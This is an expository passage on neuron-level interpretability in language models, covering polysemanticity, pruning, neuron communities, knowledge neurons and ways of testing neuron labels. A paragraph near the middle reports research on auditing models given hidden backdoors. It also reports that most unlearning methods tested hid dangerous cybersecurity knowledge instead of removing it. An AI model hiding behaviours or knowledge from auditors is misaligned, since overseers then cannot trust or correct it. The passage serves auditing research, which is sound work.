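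About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. This is a tiny share of the model's neurons, even counting the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Circuits of SAE features with the same scores were at least as large.

Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than SAE features, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices. First, those studies had used the coordinates of the layer's output as "neurons". These are coordinates of the residual stream, with no nonlinear function acting on them, and circuits built from them had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from hidden neurons. Second, the method for estimating each unit's importance caused the rest of the gap, which disappeared with a method that treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor it applied on that input.

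This experiment shows that neurons can be a compact basis for a behavior, but it doesn't use labels. The scores would be the same even if all 200 neurons were polysemantic. Using sentences built from templates also makes the task easier, because most of a neuron's other meanings never appear in them. If the phrase layer were given only texts about hot dogs, neuron 1 would look like a perfect "hot dog" neuron.

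A second experiment, which did use labels, tested questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced the answer to 257 neurons, then picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer in the way the label suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name another state's capital.

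One neuron in the "say a capital" group had an even more consistent effect. Adjusting it alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions. Its automated description was about the word "is" in references to state capitals. One could predict the switch from the group's output-side label but not from this input-side description.

The 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them partly because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group and describe neurons. Success on a few behaviors also does not show whether labeled neurons could describe a whole model. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a related measure of how much of a trace runs through the chosen units rather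 than through unexplained error. One family of Gemma transcoders scored better than neurons on this measure when only 10 to 100 units were active per token.

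## How much of a model single-neuron labels describe

If most neurons had one meaning each, a list of short labels could describe much of what a model's feed-forward layers compute. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that modern language models come close to this. Others soon disputed the claim, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as one meaning.

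### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, though people often treat superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three other explanations.

One is that features lie at an angle to the neuron axes, which can happen even when there are fewer features than neurons. The post gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A rough way to do this with four ReLU neurons is

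xy ≈ ½[ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)]

This is exact when x and y are each −1, 0 or 1. For example, when x = 1 and y = −1, only the third neuron is active, with an activation of 2, and the result is −1. "x + y" is a short and exact label for the first neuron. Someone who varied one number at a time might call this neuron polysemantic, because it responds both to a large x and to a large y, but the layer has four neurons for only two features, so it doesn't need superposition.

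Training can also stop at a solution that works well but mixes features unnecessarily. According to the post, this is one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. If two features rarely occur together, mixing them rarely causes errors, so training puts little pressure on the model to separate them.

The other two explanations don't involve feature directions. A model could represent a feature nonlinearly, so that the same direction has different meanings at different strengths. In one image network, scaling up a layer's activations changed its answer from "cougar" to "fire screen". Or a network could memorize arbitrary answers by extracting single bits from its inputs, much like a lookup table, though the known constructions are probably too delicate for training to produce.

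The author has not demonstrated any of this in a real language model, and thinks superposition probably does cause a substantial part of the polysemanticity people observe.

### Neurons that detect a word

A neuron that is active on both financial banks and river banks looks polysemantic, but it may simply detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between meanings comes from shared words. They took 407 English words with at least two quite different meanings and compared the hidden neurons' activations on four kinds of pairs, such as these:

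| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money, twice | "bank" for money and "bank" of a river |
| Different words | "bank" and "lender" | "bank" and an unrelated word |

In all nine models tested, activations were more similar when the same word had two different meanings than when two different words had the same meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the different words. The difference is 45% of the range between the most similar kind of pair (same word, same meaning) and the least similar (different words, different meanings).

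This is less surprising than it may sound, because a word starts with the same token embedding whatever it means. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the neurons don't just inherit the overlap. A higher percentage for neurons than for embeddings would support this, but the figure is 71–88% for embeddings and falls from 74% to 29% with depth for GPT-2's neurons. That looks more like an inherited signal that fades as later layers add information about the word's meaning.

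The effect on counts of polysemantic neurons is also modest. Ait Hou and Hwa found that about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a neuron flagged by standard polysemanticity scores shared a word. All of these inputs contained words with several meanings, so the figure would be lower for ordinary text. Their correction removed the flag from only about 10% of GPT-2's flagged neurons, averaged over layers, although they regard this as a lower bound.

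Learned features have the same problem. In SAEs for two models, 18–36% of the features active on these words didn't distinguish their meanings. One of these features was active on nearly half of all inputs, although its automated label was about adjectives and adverbs that describe sound or scale.

Whether a neuron that responds to both senses of the word "bank" has one meaning depends on how "meaning" is defined. "The word 'bank'" would be a short and complete input-side label for it. Ait Hou and Hwa claim only that such a neuron is not evidence of superposition, because it represents a word rather than two compressed concepts.

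### Recursive generalization

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata proposed another explanation for neurons that seem to mix topics. During training, a neuron that first detects one pattern comes to detect related ones too, which Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*. For instance, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", someone who saw only the trained neuron's examples might find the combination arbitrary.

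If a neuron responds to several things because of superposition, it hardly matters which things share it, as long as they rarely interfere. If the cause is recursive generalization, a series of small steps should connect them. Those steps give researchers a better chance of making sense of the neuron, but don't necessarily shorten its label. A complete label for this neuron still has to mention both "iy" and "do it yourself".

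Cammarata helped make the case for superposition by finding, with Chris Olah, the circuit that introduced many researchers to the idea. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were interpretable at the time, but after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them are easy to interpret.

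Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated concepts. According to *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), neurons also seemed to stay interpretable when Cammarata restricted layers to very few neurons. These are good tests because a shortage of neurons should produce superposition. But an image classifier with a fixed list of answers may need far fewer features than a language model.

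For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts *poles*, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation:

| Estimated share of poles | What they do |
|---|---|
| about 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| about 7% | two related jobs |
| about 2–4% | not yet understood |

Even 2–4% could be a lot of poles. In a model with a million neurons, it would be 40,000 to 80,000.

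Cammarata contrasts the 90% with the 2023 automated descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI. By that project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. The two figures measure different things. The 1.7% counts neurons whose descriptions predicted much of the variation in their activation, whereas the 90% is about how many jobs a pole seems to have. A neuron could have one obvious job and still fail the 2023 test because nobody can predict how strongly it responds.

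### How the threshold changes the answer

A note in the essay explains that the 90% figure is rough because it depends on the layer, on what counts as a single job (closely related idioms in two languages could be one or two), and especially on the threshold for counting an activation. A neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people connected with Trump, and a *Titanic* neuron is weakly active on steam engines and stories of other voyages. With a low threshold, each would have several related jobs. For strong activations alone, Cammarata estimates from fairly small samples that closer to 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures.

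In many of the cases where the *Titanic* neuron also seemed to have unrelated functions, the next word was "boat". The auditing tool missed this because it used only the text before the activation. This is a good reason to check what a neuron writes before calling it polysemantic. Cammarata says that closer inspection of seemingly unrelated functions almost always reveals a similar connection.

That claim needs a control, because people who look hard enough can find a connection between almost any two topics. Raters could look for common themes in both real sets of examples and sets mixed from different neurons, without knowing which were which. If they found themes in the mixed sets nearly as often, the 90% would be much weaker evidence for the claim.

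### Strong activations in Qwen3.6

Tigges and colleagues tested similar ideas on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in a companion paper to the essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

On every token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. A neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

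To count a neuron's roles, they traced the circuits it takes part in, meaning the earlier neurons that drive its activation and the later neurons that use its output, and grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare "Tornado" mode. Under this definition, two topics that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the model handles them the same way.

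AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each one. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a language model read the description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy comparison, since even a vague description such as "sports" would separate most passages about baseball from random ones. It also doesn't show how often the description would wrongly predict activity in ordinary text.

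In a harder test, a language model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron is strongly active. The score is the amount of damage from ablating the neuron that the simulated activations repair, divided by the most that could be repaired. The average was 73%. For example, if ablation does 10 units of damage and at most 8 are repairable, simulated activations that repair 5.84 units score 73%, although they undo only 58% of the total damage.

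The descriptions also made it possible to write new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarized known examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones, so this shows that the descriptions capture something about what activates a neuron strongly.

Neurons get most of their influence from activations above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. Their case for labels therefore mostly concerns the 6% of each neuron's activations in those two ranges.

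### Double negatives

Ignoring weak activations leaves out part of the model's computation, and the average loss may not reflect the omission. When a gated neuron's gate and up readings are both negative, its activation is positive but usually small, so a rule that keeps only the largest activations tends to discard these cases.

Tigges and colleagues found that double-negative activations could restore reasoning that this pruning had impaired. Most tokens in ordinary text require little reasoning, so a model can lose much of its ability to reason while its average loss hardly changes.

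Kong and colleagues found something similar for grammar. When they set only the negative values going into the nonlinear function to zero, in only a small group of neurons, the models' grammar became noticeably worse, especially on words such as determiners and prepositions. Control interventions, including one matched for its effect on overall prediction, left grammar largely intact. The damage from single layers was small but added up with depth.

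A label based on the strongest activations could miss both effects. Gerstner and Schütze's GLUScope shows how often each combination of signs occurs in a neuron, so users can at least see how much of the neuron's activity such a label ignores.

### Groups that recur across prompts

A pruned model still has a different set of active neurons on every token. It would be easier to describe with labels if the same small groups of neurons recurred. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B, using 10 million prompts and no predefined list of behaviors.

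For each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's top prediction:

score = |a · ∂ log p / ∂a|

Here a is the neuron's activation at the last token, and p is the probability of the predicted token. If a is 2 and log p rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, the score is 0.6. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected from their separate frequencies. They then used a standard algorithm to divide this network into groups, which they call communities.

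They tested each community on new prompts by measuring how far an intervention moved the model's next-token probabilities. Their measure, the KL divergence, is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability falls to 82%, and 0.7 means that it falls to about half. A community explains a set of layers on a given prompt if

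- removing the community's neurons from those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7
- removing nearly all neurons from those layers also gives at least 0.7
- keeping only the community in those layers gives at most 0.2

In the last two tests, they also kept a few "always on" neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts.

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons, each in a different layer. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". Shilov and colleagues ran 8,000 prompts ending in "an", with these median results:

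| What they removed from the six layers | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| Everything except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| Everything except the six and the four | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons in these layers are enough to preserve most predictions. Oddly, removing the six does more damage than removing nearly all the neurons. Perhaps some of the other neurons make words like "crucial" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

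The six neurons are largely redundant. On 100 prompts, with the rest of the six layers removed, the average divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons and stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 when any one was missing. This was true even of the strongest, neuron 11888 in layer 14, which lowered the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68 by itself. Removing it along with one particular other neuron raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

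Communities of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. A single community explained at least four layers on 8.7% of these prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7%.

As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled communities still covered about 3% of prompts, possibly because one important neuron can sometimes be enough. The real communities covered about seven percentage points more. "Explained" here refers only to the contributions of some feed-forward layers, while the attention layers and the other feed-forward layers run as usual.

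Of the communities that a language model sorted by function, 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", and 20% mostly suppressed a particular word. The 3% that dealt with grammar covered 15% of the explained prompts. The researchers warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

The low coverage is consistent with the pruning result, because a prediction can depend on few neurons without those neurons forming a group that recurs elsewhere. The method could also have missed many groups, since it uses only the last token of a prompt and, in any one division of the network, assigns each neuron to just one community. Coverage could be much higher with a better method, but for now about nine in ten prompts have no such explanation for even one layer.

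### A smaller share but a larger number

The pruning result comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons have to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. These are the results for the four families of ordinary models, without experts:

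| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold, to 286,000. Nobody could read that many labels to understand one token, even if every label were perfect. The much smaller circuits for particular tasks suggest that many of these neurons probably matter very little to any particular question about the model. Someone still has to work out which ones matter.

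The study also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left untouched the *shared expert*, which processes every token. With its neurons included, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss, which is still sparse but less so than the headline 7.8%.

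Labels for neurons in mixture-of-experts models have a further problem, because they may partly reflect which tokens the router sends to each expert. Neurons in an expert looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens sent to that expert. If an expert received only legal text, even a neuron that responds to nearly everything would seem to be about law. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from a simple clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, which the study hasn't tested and where the router's choice depends much less on which token it is handling.

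### The choice of text

All of these measurements depend on the text the models were given. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's two publications, argues that this dependence matters especially because people want interpretability to explain and predict surprising behavior. Explaining ordinary behavior on ordinary text is less useful. A simple test of an explanation is whether it predicts the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does.

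The reply suggests five kinds of text for testing:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- random words and phrases
- "glitch" tokens and other sequences that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that training has given special emphasis
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The reply presents no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions fail on any of these. But the concern is reasonable, because the neuron with features A and B looked like a detector of A in one collection of texts and of B in another. Shone and Dunlap also list this dependence on the dataset among the reasons many researchers gave up on neurons.

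Shilov and colleagues likewise found that their communities were sensitive to the data used to identify them. Most of their prompts came from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. They added some code, quiz questions and text in other languages, but no gibberish or jailbreaks. If researchers had seen a neuron active only on ordinary text, they might give it an ordinary label, such as "polite requests", even if it also helps the model respond to a jailbreak.

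### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Some of the dispute is about how to count and judge neurons, so better data wouldn't settle it. Cammarata counts poles, so a neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative counts as two units, each with one main job. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, both poles would have one in only 81% of neurons, and even those neurons might need two labels. It is reasonable to count either poles or whole neurons, and to judge a neuron, such as the "John" neuron, by either its inputs or its outputs.

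Cammarata and inneratom-ai also use "clean" differently. Cammarata uses it for neurons that don't mix unrelated concepts, whereas inneratom-ai's title uses it for models that need few neurons per token. A model that needed 286,000 neurons on every token, each representing a single concept, would be clean only in Cammarata's sense. So the study's results don't refute Cammarata's 90% figure, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to test it.

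Other disagreements are about facts. Superposition and recursive generalization predict different results when networks are trained from different random starts. If superposition causes the mixtures, the neurons in each network should combine different, mostly unrelated things. If recursive generalization causes them, the combinations may also differ between networks, but the things combined should nearly always be related. Another factual question, which is fairly easy to test, is whether descriptions written from ordinary text still predict activations on jailbreaks.

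How much loss is acceptable is only partly an empirical question. Experiments can show how a 2.9% rise affects a model's reasoning or grammar, but whether an explanation that leaves this out is good enough depends on its intended use.

### Choosing neurons by their labels

Testing whether labels are useful avoids much of the argument over definitions. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in open models with standard tools on practical tasks. Either Claude, acting as an AI agent, or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, its automated description and the J-lens reading of its output weights. The neurons needed no further training or labeled examples.

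These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This is about what one would expect if the labels are informative but incomplete. A trained classifier can combine many weak clues and learn the boundary between harmful and harmless text, while someone who chooses a neuron by its label has to rely on that neuron's boundary being roughly right.

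The neurons did better at steering, where their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. An output-side label may be easier to use for steering because someone who adds the vector directly doesn't need to know when the neuron would normally be active.

Success at these tasks is weak evidence about what share of a model's labels are right. Someone looking for a detector can search hundreds of thousands of neurons and needs only a few good ones, so the search could succeed even if most labels were poor. The selection also used raw passages, which contain more information than a short label.

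In another experiment, which depended less on finding a few good neurons in advance, Shone and Dunlap studied finetuned models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviors, such as backdoors. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviors. They also helped explain "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide it instead of removing it.

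## How labels mislead and how to test them

Anyone who picks a neuron by its label to detect harmful text or steer a model needs the label to be right. A borrowed name such as hidden "yum" is easy to catch, because the weights show which inputs affect the neuron. Errors in labels based on examples are harder to spot, and a wrong label can still get a high score.

### Different texts, different labels

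In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for top examples in about 625,000 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia passages, and sentences from novels. BERT is an older transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. The "neurons" in this study are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector for a marker at the start of each sentence, not hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer. But people label hidden neurons from top examples in the same way, so the paper's warning applies to them too.

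Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each collection. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song meant. Those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from the novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or bag.

Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. Random directions also had patterns in 82% of their sets, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a neuron was a special direction.

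Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection has its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbors, so they have something in common whatever the direction stands for. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, reporting between 0.56 and 1.6 per direction on average.

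Some of the meaning did carry over. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs checked, in all four collections, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show such a trend in one collection, and almost none in all four.

One way to test a label is to collect the neuron's top-activating examples separately from several kinds of text. If the examples show different patterns in different kinds of text, the label should either be broader or name the kind of text it applies to.

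### Labels for the strongest activations only

Kopf and colleagues checked the quality of PRISM's descriptions separately for four ranges of activation. Descriptions for the top quarter were about as good as the usual ones, while those for the lower quarters were worse.

A label based on a neuron's strongest examples can leave out most of the tokens on which the neuron is active. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) measured the activation of neuron 2123, in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The values form two groups, a large one around 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. The activation is above 1.0 on 11.3% of tokens, but its magnitude is above 0.1 on 70.9%. A label based on the strongest examples would describe only about a sixth of the tokens with magnitude above 0.1.

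Researchers can find this error by sampling texts from every part of the neuron's activation range and scoring the label on each part. A label that works only for activations above 1.0 can still be useful if it includes that limit.

### Labels that fail under intervention

The most thorough check of the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 XL is *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that, by their count, had a description scoring at least 0.8. (OpenAI had counted just over 1,000.)

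In their observational test, the researchers checked whether a neuron was active on everything that fit its description and on nothing else. They had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether these fit the description.

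On average, 64% of the phrases that fit a neuron's description activated the neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fit its description. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. When the researchers paired neurons with randomly chosen descriptions, the F1 score, which combines these two percentages, fell from 0.56 to zero. The descriptions therefore contained real information, but a user would often be wrong to rely on them.

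Such descriptions could score 0.8 or more because the original score used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the test excerpts. If one random excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%.

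The causal test replaces a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. Huang and colleagues use the example prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron labeled "years" carries the year that the model uses, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, which together covered 27% of all the descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometers and naming a country's capital. They swapped a share of a layer's neurons at a time, and chose the neurons in three ways:

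- by the score of a description that mentioned the concept
- by how closely the neuron's activation followed the relevant tokens
- at random

Neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones on most tasks, and more only for numbers. Neurons chosen by their activations had a much larger effect, and in the first layer the top 20% accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So the layer had neurons that mattered for these concepts, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones.

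They also found no task on which swapping a single neuron had the expected effect. This is weaker evidence against the labels than the comparison between groups, because other neurons may do the same job as a correctly labeled one.

Later studies have mostly built on the observational half. Avrahamy and colleagues adapted it to test ROTATE's descriptions, but they required only that fitting texts activate the neuron more strongly on average, a much easier standard to meet than "all and only". The nearest counterpart to the causal test is probably Arora and colleagues' experiment with labeled groups of neurons in Llama, where most groups changed the answer in line with their labels. This doesn't conflict with the causal test's result, because Arora and colleagues chose neurons partly for having descriptions that made sense.

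The size of an effect also depends on what replaces the activation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses four replacements: zero, the neuron's average over other prompts, its value on a different prompt, and its value on a prompt chosen for the purpose. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.1 on a prompt and an average of 2.0. Setting it to zero removes 2.1 times its output weights, which is everything the neuron adds. Setting it to the average removes only 0.1 times those weights, which is what the neuron adds for this prompt in particular. A neuron that looks essential when set to zero could therefore look irrelevant when set to its average.

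An intervention also needs a control. Shilov and colleagues compared removing their six "an" neurons with removing six random neurons. Removing the random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Without this comparison, the large effect of removing the "an" neurons could be explained as the usual result of damaging a model.

### Do "knowledge neurons" store facts?

Researchers label some neurons as storing a fact. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term *knowledge neuron* for neurons that express a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. The study used BERT and 27,738 facts, with several differently worded prompts for each fact.

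For each prompt, they scored every neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero to its normal value ā and adding up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

score = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

Here P′ is the rate at which P changes with the neuron's activation. The researchers kept neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score, and then only those shared by most prompts for the fact. This left about four neurons per fact. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When the researchers chose neurons by activation alone, the changes were below 2%.

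Part of this result follows from the method. For a single neuron, the integral equals P(ā) − P(0), which is how much probability the answer loses when the neuron is set to zero. It is therefore not very surprising that removing high-scoring neurons lowers the probability. It is more informative that the same neurons mattered for different wordings, and that facts about different relations shared almost none of them.

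The examples also fit a simpler label, since the two neurons for Dublin may respond mainly to wording about capitals. They were most active on sentences that called Dublin "the capital and largest city" of Ireland and much less active on one that called it an iconic destination. Two facts about the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, which is consistent with the simpler label.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. BERT had to choose between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". The method found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural (neuron 1094 in layer 9). Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words such as "several". It had the same effect on "scattered", which can go with a singular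 noun but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons hold patterns of which tokens occur together, and that such patterns are not knowledge.

They also point out that the effects rarely change the model's answer. Removing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. Similarly, a factual answer whose probability drops by 29%, say from 60% to 43%, may well still be the model's first choice.

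Another of their tests used ROME, a method that edits a feed-forward layer's weights. After one edit, GPT-2 XL named Rome as the capital of Canada but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". A person who had learned either "fact" would apply it in both wordings.

If the model fails the reversed question, "knows the capital of Canada" is too broad a label for whatever the edit changed. The model may still store something, because it could store the step from Canada to Ottawa separately from the step back. How much the failure proves depends on what it means to store a fact.

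Balogh argues that in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, neurons said to store facts instead adjust predictions that attention has already supplied. Balogh used the method of Dai and colleagues to find the top 20 neurons for each of 20 prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to a set of 27 general-purpose neurons, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. Eight of these neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts, which would be odd if each stored a different fact. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points.

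That increase is puzzling, because removing a single neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. The neurons may interact, or they may have been ranked by the size of their scores, regardless of sign. Balogh also tested only one layer of one small model, and left open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

Other recent work gives more support to the view that feed-forward layers store facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found neurons in early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that respond to a particular person or thing, even when the text uses an alias, a misspelling or a name in another language. Activating such a neuron at a placeholder token could give the model access to facts about that person or thing. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes the evidence that feed-forward layers store facts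 as strong.

That claim is about layers, and a layer can store a fact in the combined weights of many neurons even when no single neuron should be labeled with that fact. For a neuron, "makes 'Dublin' more likely after questions about Ireland's capital" is a safer label than "stores the capital of Ireland" because researchers can test it directly with an intervention.

### Rare neurons and balanced tests

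A neuron that is good at finding French can still be active mostly on other text, because French is rare. Descriptions of rarely active neurons have the same problem. Suppose a neuron is active on 0.1% of tokens. Its description correctly flags 95% of the tokens on which the neuron is active, but it also flags 5% of the others. In a million tokens, that gives:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
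|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flags (1.9%) are right. On a balanced test, with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the same description would be right 95% of the time. The 1.9% figure is the relevant one for predicting activity in ordinary text. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

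Many tests of descriptions, including Goodfire's detection test, are balanced or nearly so. Both a very good description and a nearly useless one can score high on such a test. Plain accuracy on ordinary text doesn't help either, because a description that never flags anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

### Scores that barely change when the label gets worse

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two sanity checks for scores that measure how well a label fits a neuron. Both start with a correct label, represented as a list of the inputs it covers. The missing labels test randomly removes half of these inputs, which makes the label too specific, like "black cats" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra labels test doubles the list by adding random inputs, which makes the label too general. The score should fall in both tests.

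Five scores change as follows for the neuron that is active on 1,000 of a million tokens, assuming its activation is either 0 or 1. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are active, and recall is the share of active tokens that the label flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of inactive tokens that the label doesn't flag.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
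|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, flags 1,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half missing, flags 500 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Twice too many, flags 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 95% hits, 5% false alarms | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Precision doesn't penalize a label that is too specific, and recall doesn't penalize one that is too general. Balanced accuracy hardly changes even when half of the inputs a label flags are false positives. F1 and correlation fall in every row, and they also drop for the description with 5% false alarms.

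Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on vision and language models. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap between the two sets of inputs (IoU), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures came from rare concepts. In their theoretical analysis, every score except recall passed the extra labels test for concepts that cover more than 10% of inputs.

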